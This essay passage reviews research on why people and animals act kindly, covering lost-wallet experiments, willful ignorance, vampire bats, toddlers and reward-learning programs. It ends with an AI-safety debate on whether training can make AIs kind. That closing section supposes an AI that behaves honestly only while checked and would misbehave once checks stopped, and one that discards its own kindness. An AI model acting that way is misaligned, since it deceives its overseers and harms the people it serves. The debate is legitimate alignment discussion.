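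Francey and Bergmüller (2012), in *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good*, left litter on benches at bus stops in Geneva and watched 93 people waiting alone. Some of the litter was cleared by 16 of the 49 people who had a picture of eyes above the bench and 12 of the 44 who had a picture of flowers, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 28 who cleared litter, those who had the picture of eyes spent about twice as long doing it. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the pictures may also have affected who chose to start.

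The belief that a real person is watching seems to matter more. In *Being watched*, Cañigueral and Hamilton (2019) showed 32 people video clips of someone asking them questions. They told participants that some of the clips were live, but all were recordings. Participants made more generous choices when they thought the person could see them. Similarly, Raihani and Bshary cite a study in which churchgoers gave less when the collection came round in closed bags rather than open baskets.

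Larger gifts may depend less on an audience. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, 200 people in seven countries each received $10,000 from two wealthy donors, with almost no conditions. The researchers asked half of them to tell their Twitter followers how they spent the money and the other half to keep it private. On average, participants used more than $6,400 to benefit other people, including almost $1,700 given to charity. The researchers had predicted that the public group would be more generous, but the two groups were similarly generous. However, the researchers still learned how the private group spent the money, so its members had a small audience too.

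### Larger sums

Most experiments on kindness use small sums, so participants may be generous only because giving costs them little. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 comparisons between smaller and larger stakes, with 3,233 participants. In dictator games, people gave a slightly smaller share when the stakes were higher (0.14 standard deviations). At that difference, a random person with less at stake would give a larger share than a random person with more at stake roughly 54% of the time. In ultimatum games, the stakes made almost no difference to the share people offered (0.02 standard deviations).

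A strategic proposer has a reason not to lower her offer when the stakes rise, because she loses more if the recipient refuses. This could explain why the two games gave different results, but the difference was too uncertain to establish that. The dictator games also involved little money, with a "high" stake of $20 or less in half of them. Larney and colleagues estimate that stakes a hundred times larger would reduce the share by 0.44 standard deviations, but few studies have tested such large differences.

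*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* reports an experiment in which people promised a share of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000, with about 170 people in each group. People promised a smaller share of the larger prizes. Nobody seems to have promised all of the €1,000, although giving everything is the most common choice in experiments of this kind with small sums. But people still promised about 20% of the €1,000 on average, and the number who promised exactly half hardly changed with the size of the prize. Promising money that one may never receive is easier than handing it over, so these figures may overstate what people would give from their own savings.

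People become somewhat less generous as the stakes rise, as they would if self-interest and other motives were both at work. If the other motives disappeared as soon as acting on them became expensive, generosity would fall much more steeply.

### Lost wallets in 40 countries

People seem to respond differently to larger sums when the money belongs to someone else, as in a lost wallet, than when an experimenter has given it to them, as in a dictator game. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities. A research assistant gave each wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, theatre, post office or public office, saying he had found it in the street and was in a hurry. The wallets were transparent cases, each containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent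 of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

On average, employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Reporting rates rose in 38 of the 40 countries, with no statistically significant fall in the other two. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with $94.15. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to forecast the American results.

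| Money in the wallet | Reported in the three countries | Public's forecast for the US | Economists' forecast for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists correctly predicted that reporting would rise with the amount of money. The public overestimated honesty when the wallet was empty and underestimated it when the wallet was full. The researchers questioned them further and found that they expected self-interest to grow with the money and gave little weight to people's dislike of feeling like thieves.

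A self-interested fear of being caught with a larger sum does not seem to explain the result. The effect of the money did not depend meaningfully on whether other people were present, whether the building had security cameras, or how strict the lost-property laws were in different American states. People in surveys also did not expect a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, they got back more than 98% of the money, so employees weren't reporting the wallets and keeping the cash.

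Concern for the owner explains part of the honesty. The researchers left the key out of some wallets that contained $13.45. The key was useful only to the owner, so it gave employees a reason to help the owner without making the wallet more tempting to keep. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key.

Concern alone cannot easily explain why more money led to more honesty. Suppose an employee cares about the owner's money 40% as much as her own. Each extra dollar in the wallet gives her a dollar more to gain by keeping it, and her concern for the owner offsets only 40 cents of that, so she should be less likely to return a fuller wallet. She would become more likely to return it only if keeping each extra dollar also made her feel worse about herself, by the equivalent of more than 60 cents. Cohn and colleagues call this theft aversion. In their surveys,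 people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money, but the key made no reliable difference.

Theft aversion resembles guilt at breaking one's own rules more than the guilt aversion in the economists' equation. The survey evidence for it is indirect, because respondents only imagined how they would feel. The experiment tested employees at work and, as Scientific American points out, does not show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. An employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back would have counted as not reporting it. This might affect the comparison between countries, where reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%, more than it affects the measured effect of adding money, which was about the same size in countries with high and low rates.

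### Avoiding the request

Someone who likes giving should welcome a chance to give, while someone who gives only because she hates refusing should try to avoid being asked. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) used this difference to separate the two motives in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. They raised money door to door near Chicago for a local children's hospital and for an out-of-state charity that few residents knew. Some of the 7,668 households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier that gave the hour when a fundraiser would call. A third group received a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

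Without a warning, 41% of households opened the door, compared with about 37% with the flyer and 32% with the flyer and box. The flyer alone did not reduce the share of households that gave, perhaps because it helped some willing donors to be at home while others went out. The box reduced this share from about 7% to 5% for the hospital and from 5% to 3% for the other charity. Almost all of the lost gifts were $10 or less.

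Anyone who wanted to give but disliked talking to fundraisers could have sent a cheque or donated online, but only one household did. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing the hospital's fundraiser in person was as unpleasant as losing $3.75, and refusing the other charity's was as unpleasant as losing $1.44. They also estimate that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit.

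This unpleasantness could come from guilt or from worry about what the fundraiser will think. Twelve percent of the households that could tick the box did so, telling the fundraiser, and perhaps their neighbours, that they did not want to be asked. That suggests they disliked refusing face to face more than looking ungenerous. The larger gifts did not fall, so some people probably did want to give. The results concern a stranger's request at the door, so people who avoided it may still have given willingly to charities they chose themselves.

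### Avoiding the facts

People can also avoid learning how their choices will affect others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber let dictators choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic game, the other person got $1 if the dictator took $6 and $5 if the dictator took $5. In another version, dictators did not know whether taking $6 would hurt or help the other person, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. Many did not click, and people behaved much less generously than in the basic game.

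Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, using a double-blind procedure to keep people's choices anonymous. Fear of the experimenter's disapproval is therefore unlikely to explain it. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in *Ignorance by choice* (2023). When people could easily learn how their choices would affect others, 40% avoided doing so. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people had that option than when the experimenters gave them the information.

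A thoroughly selfish person has no reason to click the button, so we can infer little about motive from ignorance alone. The fall in altruistic choices is better evidence, because it comes from people who would have been generous if they had known the facts. If they had cared about the other person, they would have wanted to know. More probably, they wanted to think well of themselves and could do so while taking the $6, as long as they weren't sure it hurt anyone.

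Some of the ignorance has less to do with selfishness. According to *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when learning the facts took a click, 25% when either choice took a click, and only 3% when staying ignorant took a click. Many may not have bothered to click, although ignorance is also harder to excuse when someone has actively chosen it.

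*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* compared choices in which people could gain something with choices in which they could not. When people divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% chose ignorance. When they divided it between other people and had to choose between fairness and efficiency, 20.4% did. When there was no such conflict, 13.5% still did. People therefore do not always avoid information to have an excuse to be selfish. Some may want to avoid a difficult decision or the effort of making it.

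### Small fines and payments

A person who calculates should do less of something when it becomes more expensive. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment in ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late to collect their children. The number of late parents rose to about twice its earlier level and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

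Parents may have felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting until the fine let them pay for the extra time. But a calculating parent might have reacted in the same way. Before the fine, she did not know what would happen if she kept coming late, and the teachers might have refused to look after her child. After the fine was introduced, she might have concluded that paying 10 shekels was the worst she had to fear. Gneezy and Rustichini discussed this explanation, and their experiment cannot rule it out.

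They found something similar among schoolchildren who collected donations for charity in pairs. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average, while those promised 1% of what they collected brought in 154 and those promised 10% brought in 219. This result is harder to explain by what the payment taught the children about possible penalties. The small payment seems more likely to have made them think of collecting as a badly paid job.

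Small payments do not always reduce kindness. The electricity company in California had been offering customers $25 to join its scheme, and argued that this would work far better than letting neighbours see who joined. Yoeli and colleagues estimate that the payment raised sign-ups by only 0.9 percentage points, about a seventh of the effect of being seen. If larger payments worked in proportion, the company would have had to offer $174 to get the same increase as being seen produced. The $25 may have been too little to attract people who calculate what they will gain, and it does not seem to have put off many of the others.

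### Vivid victims

If concern for others moves people to give, they should give more to a child whose name and face they know than to a larger number of anonymous children. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found this in their 2007 experiments, but later evidence is much weaker. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the available experiments in 2016 and found that identifying a victim had only a small average effect, equivalent to a correlation of 0.05. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated part of the 2007 work with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

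These results are only weak evidence against concern as a motive. A photograph and a name may not make people feel much more concern, especially if they see dozens of similar appeals every year. Batson's experiments, in which participants watched someone suffer and could take her place, were a stronger test.

### Habits carried into a new setting

If kindness is a habit, people should stay kind for a while after moving to a setting where kindness no longer benefits them. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this in their 2016 experiment, in which people played one-shot games after either long or short repeated ones. The chance of another round was seven in eight in the long games, where cooperation became common, and one in eight in the short ones, where it became rare. People who had played the long games were then more generous, more trusting, and more willing to punish selfishness.

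If people had calculated afresh in every game, their earlier games would not have affected their behavior, because the one-shot games were identical for both groups. A stable concern for other people would not explain the difference either, because the experimenters assigned people to the groups at random. The effect was concentrated among people who relied on rules of thumb, which suggests habit rather than a change in how people felt about strangers in general.

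The one-shot games came straight after the others, so the experiment does not show how long such a habit lasts. Raihani and Bshary cite work suggesting that people bring rules of thumb from daily life into the laboratory but can adjust them quickly to the conditions there. This fits the fall in cooperation, described earlier, among people who repeatedly played games in which cooperating could not benefit them.

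### Forecasting cooperation without equilibria

Models of habits that change with experience can also predict cooperation. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (2024), Drew Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder built a simple model of how people play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A player's chance of opening with cooperation depends on how much the game favours cooperation and on her results from opening with cooperation or defection in earlier games. After the opening move, she responds only to what happened in the previous round. On data not used to fit it, the model predicted cooperation at least as well as models with more parameters and machine-learning methods that are harder to interpret.

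The players in this model don't work out an equilibrium, but Ann's game shows why they can still be predictable. Suppose there is a 75% chance of another round, and each person in a room either follows the grim trigger or always defects. As before, against the grim trigger, cooperating earns $12 on average and defecting earns $8. Against someone who always defects, cooperating earns $3 and defecting earns $4.

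If 30% of the people in the room follow the grim trigger, cooperating earns 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 3 = $5.70 on average and defecting earns 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = $5.20. Players who tend to repeat whatever has paid better will gradually cooperate more. If only 10% follow the grim trigger, cooperating earns $3.90 and defecting earns $4.40, so players who learn in the same way and play for the same money will gradually stop cooperating.

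Equilibrium theory allows both outcomes, because everyone following the grim trigger is stable in this game and so is everyone defecting. It does not predict which outcome a given group will reach or how quickly. Because a learning model starts from what people are doing now, it can predict both, as well as how cooperation will change if a session goes on longer.

The model's success shows only that we can often predict how much a group will cooperate without assuming that its members think far ahead. It does not prove that people learn without thinking, because careful reasoners would also cooperate more after meeting cooperative partners.

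### When people have different motives

The table at the start describes people with a single motive, but most groups probably contain people with different ones. The electricity scheme illustrates how this changes a forecast. If 1,000 residents responded as Yoeli's did, and nobody was put off by being seen, 30 would sign up either way, 58 would sign up only when their neighbours could see, and 912 would not sign up at all. We can suppose that the 30 act from feeling, although some might sign up out of habit or because they particularly dislike blackouts.

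If the company replaces the public sheets with anonymous ones, sign-ups will fall from 88 to 30. They would not fall if all volunteers acted from feeling, and they would fall to zero if all volunteers cared only about reputation. The mix of motives also matters when recruiting for a job that nobody will see. Only 30 of the 88 people on the public list would do it, but everyone on the shorter anonymous list would.

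The same averages could come from a population in which everyone has the same mixed motives. Each resident would then have an 8.8% chance of signing a public sheet and a 3.0% chance of signing an anonymous one. Observing each person once cannot distinguish the two populations, however many people take part, but the company could ask the same people about two similar schemes, first with a public sheet and then with an anonymous one. About 30 of the 88 who signed in public should sign again if people have different motives, but only about three if everyone is alike and decides afresh each time.

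## Kindness without strategy in animals, children and simple learning programs

The residents who would sign an anonymous sheet for the electricity scheme get no credit from their neighbours, so they don't need to predict what the neighbours will think. It is less clear whether someone who couldn't make such predictions would still be kind. Animals, small children and simple computer programs are useful test cases because some of them help others even though they can probably do little or no strategic reasoning.

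Noticing what someone needs, learning from reward and reasoning about how someone will respond are easily confused. A waiter who sees a diner struggling with her coat and helps her into it has noticed what she needs. If helping with coats has tended to bring him larger tips, and he does it more often as a result, he has learned from reward, even if he is unaware of the connection. If he helps because he has recognised her as a restaurant critic and expects a better review, he is reasoning about how she will respond, and only this is explicit strategic reasoning.

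### Vampire bats

Common vampire bats live on blood, and a bat that finds none may beg from its roost-mates by licking their mouths. Another bat will sometimes regurgitate part of its meal, which can save the hungry bat from starving. In 1984 Gerald Wilkinson reported that bats seemed to repay these meals, and the behaviour became a textbook example of reciprocity.

*Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) shows that some of the evidence is thin. Wilkinson kept nine bats from two populations together and let one go hungry each night. Twelve of the 13 meals he observed came from a member of the hungry bat's own population. Hungry bats had six chances to receive food from an unrelated bat they had fed before, and they received it four times.

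A later experiment produced 204 food donations over two years in a captive colony. The more food a bat received from a partner over the whole period, the more it gave that partner. Once Carter and Wilkinson controlled for food received and grooming, kinship did not help predict donations. But a partner's most recent donation only weakly predicted what the bat gave next (a correlation of 0.28), and about four different bats fed each hungry one. If the bats had been playing tit for tat, their donations would have matched much more closely.

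In the wild, bats share food mostly with relatives. Mothers feeding their pups made up 70% of the 110 donations that Wilkinson saw in Costa Rica. Of the 21 other donations where he knew how closely the bats were related, only one was between unrelated bats. Carter and Wilkinson suggest that bats form lasting bonds, usually with relatives, and feed those companions.

Some researchers count food sharing among vampire bats as reciprocity only if bats also withhold help from partners who stop repaying, which nobody had tested in 2013. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015) describes an experiment that kept particular bats from feeding a hungry female. She received less food when the excluded bat was a past donor than when it was another bat, so her donors were not interchangeable. Females that had fed more unrelated bats in earlier years had more donors and received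 more food. The amounts different donors gave also became more uneven, so bats may respond in more than one way when a partner cannot repay them. The experiment does not settle whether bats withhold food from partners who stop repaying.

Vampire bats are slow to start sharing food with strangers. Carter and Wilkinson kept five females from different sites together, and in tests up to day 36 hungry bats begged the others for food but never received any. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (Carter, Farine and colleagues, 2020), strangers put together groomed each other more and more before either gave the other blood. New food-sharing relationships were rare, and those that formed tended to be mutual. Starting with grooming is prudent, because a bat loses little if a stranger fails to groom it back. A bat that grows fonder of whoever grooms it, and feeds only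 those it is fond of, will behave the same way without understanding why this is prudent.

### Favours remembered as feelings

Gabriele Schino and Filippo Aureli have proposed that monkeys and apes keep track of favours through such feelings. *Reciprocal Altruism in Primates* calls this emotional bookkeeping. When one monkey grooms another or supports it in a fight, the recipient likes the helper a little more, and it later favours the companions it likes best. It doesn't have to remember who did what or expect anything in return. One feeling can combine the effects of grooming, food and support in fights, which would be hard to compare separately. Because the feeling changes slowly, it would explain why exchanges between primates are often more balanced over long periods than over short ones.

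Schino and Aureli (2010), in *A few misunderstandings about reciprocal altruism*, argue that reciprocity is not always mentally demanding, and that biologists need not look for an immediate return for every favour. Across 22 primate species, females gave more grooming to companions who groomed them more, even after researchers accounted for kinship.

Such patterns can have simpler explanations. According to *Emotional Bookkeeping and High Partner Selectivity*, two animals that usually stay near each other may groom each other often without keeping any record of past grooming. Controlled experiments with primates have also mostly failed to show reciprocity. In *Short-Term Reciprocity in Macaque's Social Decision-Making* (Ballesta, Reymond and Duhamel, 2019), pairs of macaques took turns choosing whether to give each other juice or an unpleasant puff of air. They reciprocated the air puffs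 but not the juice.

Norway rats give more help, and sooner, to partners that have helped them before, according to *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats*. They also give more help to hungry partners, and *The smell of hunger* traces this to the partner's odour. A rat can therefore respond to a partner's need and past behaviour without any idea of what the partner is thinking.

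In birds, repayment can take so long that it is easy to miss. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-year study of superb starlings in Kenya. Helpers bring food to other birds' chicks, and many starlings switch between breeding and helping during their lives. Reciprocal helping could be observed in 528 pairs and occurred in 142 of them, with an average gap of 272 days. The starlings preferred to help particular unrelated birds. A helper may also benefit without being repaid, because its group grows larger, but this would not explain that preference. Earl and colleagues did not expect the birds to remember and match exact amounts of help.

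Biologists have not settled how common animal reciprocity is. *Game theory in biology* describes a growing tendency to look for other explanations and cites a review that found that firm evidence of reciprocity is rare.

Computer models can at least show whether emotional bookkeeping would work. In *Emotions and courtship help bonded pairs cooperate*, Sadedin, Duéñez-Guzmán and Leibo (2023) simulated 500 agents that formed pairs and played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent's attachment to its partner was a number that rose or fell after every round by amounts that evolved. Agents sometimes mistook cooperation for defection or the reverse.

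A simple example shows how a running total helps. Suppose attachment rises by 1 when a partner seems to cooperate and falls by 4 when he seems to defect, and that one observation in ten is wrong. A partner who always cooperates will seem to do so 90% of the time, so attachment to him rises by 0.5 a round on average. A partner who defects one time in five will seem to cooperate only 74% of the time, and attachment to him falls by 0.3 a round. An agent that remembered only the last round could not tell these two partners apart.

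In most of the simulations without deceit, bookkeeping made cooperation more resistant to mistakes. Cooperation did even better when agents could first test each other in rounds that did not affect their payoffs, much as vampire bats groom each other before they share blood.

### Toddlers who help and give

In 2006 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether toddlers help strangers without being asked. In one task, an experimenter dropped a pen and tried and failed to reach it. In another, he walked into a closed cabinet with his hands full. Of 24 children aged 18 months, 22 helped at least once, and most did so before the experimenter had looked at them or mentioned the problem. They received no reward or praise. When he threw the object down on purpose, they seldom returned it, so they were responding to what he seemed to want.

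The toddlers might still have learned to help from earlier rewards. Audun Dahl and Celia Brownell point out that parents encourage small children to help and thank them when they do. But in 2008 Warneken and Tomasello found that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for each act of help later helped less than those who had received nothing. A child who helped for rewards should have kept helping at least as much while she still hoped for another toy.

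Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello (2012) measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal. The children's pupils shrank by similar amounts whether they helped an adult themselves or saw someone else do it, and stayed wider when nobody helped. This suggests that they wanted the adult to get help, whether or not they gave it themselves, like Batson's participants who were pleased when someone's trouble ended even though they hadn't helped.

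Toddlers also seem to enjoy giving. In *Giving Leads to Happiness in Young Children* (2012), Lara Aknin, Kiley Hamlin and Elizabeth Dunn asked 20 children under two to give treats to a puppet. The children looked happier when they gave treats than when they received them, and happiest when they gave away one of their own. In a later study, *Happy Little Benefactor*, young children from two cultures were happier after sharing and after helping with a practical task, but not after comforting someone.

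*Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* (Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, with 134 children aged 16 to 24 months. Toddlers in earlier studies might simply have enjoyed doing what an adult asked, so the researchers also asked each child to give themselves a treat. Raters who saw only the children's faces scored their happiness from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 5 was a small smile.

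| What had just happened | Average happiness |
|---|---|
| The child gave the puppet one of her own treats | 5.07 |
| The child gave the puppet a treat supplied by the experimenter | 5.16 |
| The experimenter gave the puppet a treat | 4.94 |
| The child received eight treats | 4.32 |
| The child gave herself a treat | 4.21 |

The children do not seem to have smiled because they were following instructions, since those asked to give themselves a treat looked no happier doing so than when they received a windfall. Children were also no happier giving away their own treats than the experimenter's, so the extra pleasure in sacrifice that the earlier study found may not be real.

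The table also shows that children were nearly as happy when they only watched the puppet get a treat, which suggests that most of their pleasure did not come from giving. They may have been pleased for the puppet or amused by it, because it pushed each treat into its bowl with its nose and said "yum". It did not do this when the children received treats or gave themselves one. Tan and colleagues found that children were no happier when the puppet acted more enthusiastically, which is some evidence against amusement. A fairer comparison would have the puppet do something equally funny while the child ate.

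### When children begin to care who is watching

Children notice other people's opinions before those opinions affect their generosity. Sara Botto and Philippe Rochat (2018) found that two-year-olds changed how they played with a toy depending on whether an adult was watching and whether the adult had seemed pleased or displeased. But Warneken and Tomasello (2013) found that children of the same age helped about as often whether or not a parent was in the room.

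By age five, children are more generous when they have an audience. Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) found that five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching, while chimpanzees behaved no differently when another chimpanzee was watching. The same year, Kristin Leimgruber and colleagues found that five-year-olds gave more when the recipient could see what they were giving.

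A five-year-old who gives more in front of others may be reasoning that they will like her for it, or she may only feel shy about looking mean. Children's offers in the ultimatum game change with age in a way that suggests they get better at anticipating others' responses throughout their school years. Children therefore help and share several years before they are much good at anticipating how others will respond.

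### Programs that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought higher rewards. The simplest such programs therefore have only one of the three abilities, adjusting their behavior to past rewards.

Suppose two such programs repeatedly play Ann's and Ben's parts in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without remembering earlier rounds. Defecting always earns more in a single round, so both learn to defect and end up with $1 each instead of $3. Programs that remember the last round could learn tit for tat, but returning cooperation earns more only if the other program already responds to it.

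In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues found similar results in more complicated games. In one, two programs collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, and learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. In another, the programs controlled two wolves that got a larger reward if both were close to the prey when one caught it, and they learned to hunt together. Self-interested learners can cooperate, but only if cooperating increases each one's own reward as they learn.

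Edward Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) changed what the programs were rewarded for. They borrowed a formula from economics in which people dislike both earning less than others and earning more. For two players,

reward = own earnings − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which one is ahead oneself)

Let β be 0.6 and α be zero for Ann's program. Defecting on a cooperator still earns $5, but the $5 lead reduces its value by $3, to $2, so cooperating is better, at $3. If Ben's program defects, Ann's still does better by defecting. If Ben's program cooperates with probability q, Ann's gets an average value of 3q from cooperating and 1 + q from defecting, so it learns to cooperate if Ben's cooperates more than half the time. Two such programs can settle into cooperation, but they will settle into defection if they start out too uncooperative.

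Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five programs in two games. In one, the programs had to clean a river so that apples would grow, and a dislike of earning more than the others led programs to clean more. In the other, they could destroy an orchard by picking too fast, and a dislike of earning less led some programs to fine those who took too much. These programs need information about what others earn, but they don't have to predict how anyone will respond.

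Jakob Foerster and colleagues (2018) gave programs a limited ability to make such predictions. An ordinary learner treats its partner's current behaviour as fixed, but Foerster's programs calculated how their own behaviour would change what the partner learned next. If Ann's program cooperates only after Ben's has cooperated, Ben's will learn that cooperating brings better results. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of these programs mostly learned to play something like tit for tat, while pairs of ordinary learners mostly learned to defect.

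The programs cooperated without any dislike of inequality, so strategic reasoning can replace concern for others as a way to get programs to cooperate. But the original method needed a lot of information about the partner. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025) reduced this need by training programs to work out from long records of play how their partners were learning.

### Simulated guilt

*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023; published in a journal in 2025 as *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*) uses simulations to show when a simple form of guilt can survive. The agents play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and tend to copy others who score well. "Guilt" means that an agent loses points after it defects.

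Two of the six strategies start by defecting, lose g points for it, and then cooperate for the other nine rounds. An agent with non-social guilt does this whatever its partner does. An agent with social guilt does it only if its partner also loses points for having defected, and otherwise keeps defecting. It loses s points to find out how its partner has reacted. The other four strategies are to always cooperate, to always defect, and to keep defecting while losing points for either social or non-social guilt.

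When everyone can meet everyone else, social guilt has the advantage over plain defection if

g + 11s < 9(b − c),

where b is what cooperating gives the partner and c is what it takes from the cooperator. Two agents with social guilt gain b − c in each of nine rounds, after paying g and s once. Against a plain defector, such an agent pays s in all ten rounds and gains nothing. If b is 2, c is 1 and g is 2, the condition holds when s is 0.5 but fails when s is 0.7. The penalty g must also be larger than c, because otherwise an agent does better to keep defecting and put up with the guilt.

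Non-social guilt does not survive in these populations. It does better than social guilt in direct competition because it avoids s, but plain defectors then exploit it for nine rounds out of ten. Social guilt can then replace the defectors, and the cycle repeats.

The results change when agents meet and copy only their neighbours. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, social guilt was the most common strategy for values of g from about 1 to 8 when b was 2 and s was small. In networks where a few agents had many connections, even non-social guilt became fairly common when b was 4. Guilty agents formed clusters, so they mostly met others who would cooperate with them.

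These agents copy successful neighbours rather than learn from their own rewards, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The simulations also start with guilt already present, so they do not explain how it might arise. In Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock said that one study built on so many assumptions cannot support strong conclusions, but that it helps map where guilt could last.

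### Exploitation and slow adjustment

An agent that relies on feelings is easy to exploit if others can fake the signs it responds to. In the example above, a partner who cheats one time in five but hides it will seem as loyal as one who never cheats, so attachment to him will keep growing. Sadedin and colleagues let some agents defect while appearing to cooperate. When deceit carried little or no penalty, it destroyed cooperation under most conditions, and emotional bookkeeping often made matters worse. Courtship and bookkeeping together restored cooperation only when the penalty was very large.

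The simulated guilt has the same weakness, since social guilt protects an agent only if its partner's penalty is real. Rosenstock observes that saying sorry is "basically free" for today's chatbots.

The program with β = 0.6 will keep cooperating with a partner who openly defects 40% of the time, because cooperating is worth 1.8 to it and defecting 1.6. The partner then earns $3.80 a round and the program $1.80. If each dollar it was behind also counted as a loss of 20 cents (α = 0.2), the program would cooperate only with partners who cooperate more than two-thirds of the time. This would protect it from such a partner without any strategic reasoning. But a partner who can predict how a simple learner will respond has a further advantage, and in 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues trained programs that exploited simpler learners in this way.

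Bats and toddlers are less exposed to these dangers because they mostly deal with relatives and familiar companions. For them, noticing need and growing fond of those who treat them well may be enough. These abilities are less useful when circumstances change suddenly. Suppose an agent's attachment to its partner has reached 30 and the partner then starts defecting every round. With the numbers used earlier, attachment falls by 3.5 a round on average, so it will take about nine rounds of defection to disappear. Someone able to reason about her partner might stop trusting him before he first defected if she had heard that he was leaving town for good.

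## Language models and the argument about trained kindness

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude have many examples of human kindness to copy, unlike programs that learn only from the rewards in simple games. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. They then usually ask people to compare the model's answers, train a second program to predict which answers people prefer, and use that program's scores to reward the model. Researchers call this second stage reinforcement learning from human feedback.

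In 2024, users of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, discussed whether very powerful AIs would be at least slightly nice to humans. One participant argued that training could make them nice, because people are nice without having to understand why niceness benefits them. The argument has four premises.

| | Premise | Support from evidence about people |
|---|---|---|
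| 1 | Evolution favoured people who could live together in groups, and this made them generally nice, at least to those they see as their own | Plausible, but the models of evolution show only how it could have happened |
| 2 | People who are not psychopaths are nice because it feels good, not because they have worked out that it pays | Partly supported |
| 3 | An agent can therefore be nice without understanding game theory | Well supported |
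| 4 | Training with human feedback could produce a similar drive in an AI | None either way |

The second premise claims too much, because people act out of concern, guilt and habit as well as pleasure, and many cooperate in repeated games to influence their partners. But the argument needs only some motive other than calculation, and people who give in anonymous one-shot games seem to have one. The fact that toddlers help strangers supports the third premise. The fourth is about AI, so experiments on people cannot test it. The participant concluded only that nothing rules out training an AI to be nice, not that selection always leads to niceness.

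### Other ways to win trust

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had already criticized this kind of reasoning in *Niceness is unnatural*. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably because kind people formed alliances and won trust more easily. Soares points out that an agent could get these benefits in other ways, such as building a record of honesty, making its thinking easy for others to read, or merging completely with a potential ally.

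The shop manager described earlier illustrates his point. Ann could safely hire Ben if guilt would keep him from stealing. But if she could check the till from home every evening, she could safely hire him even if he felt no guilt. Training that rewards honest behaviour might produce either kind of manager, and the one without guilt would start stealing when the checks stopped.

Soares also argues that human kindness depends on many details that could easily have been different, such as how far people adopt each other's goals, how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating they notice, and how they protect themselves from people who only pretend to be friendly. The simulated agents that kept a running total of attachment show how much one such detail can matter. In the earlier example, their total fell by 4 whenever a partner seemed to defect. If it fell by 12 instead, the agents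 would gradually turn against a partner who always cooperated. If it fell by only 1, they would grow fonder of a partner who cheated a fifth of the time.

Soares's next objection is about empathy. People probably understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might represent humans and itself in quite different ways, and might have nothing that corresponds closely to pain. Soares uses this example to show that the same training can affect different kinds of mind differently, though he leaves open the possibility that an AI could have empathy.

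Finally, an AI that became kind might not stay kind once it started thinking about its own goals. It might be considerate toward particular people but reach selfish conclusions when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. It could then resolve the conflict by removing its kindness and getting the same benefits another way. Or it might notice that it is kind only to people it can see, and either become kind to everyone or decide that its kindness was a mistake.

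Defenders of the original argument agree that recreating the pressures of human evolution would be an unreliable way to make an AI kind. They reply that developers can instead study how kindness works in living people and build something with the same effect. They add that developers already train language models to imitate people, most of whom are at least somewhat kind.

Defenders also draw the opposite conclusion from the long list of details. If ten separate features of human life each made people a little kinder, then kindness does not depend on one rare accident, and a different kind of mind may have other features that do the same. Some defenders argue only for a very small amount of kindness, enough for a powerful AI to spare humans when this would take almost no effort. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that training would make an AI more kind rather than less.

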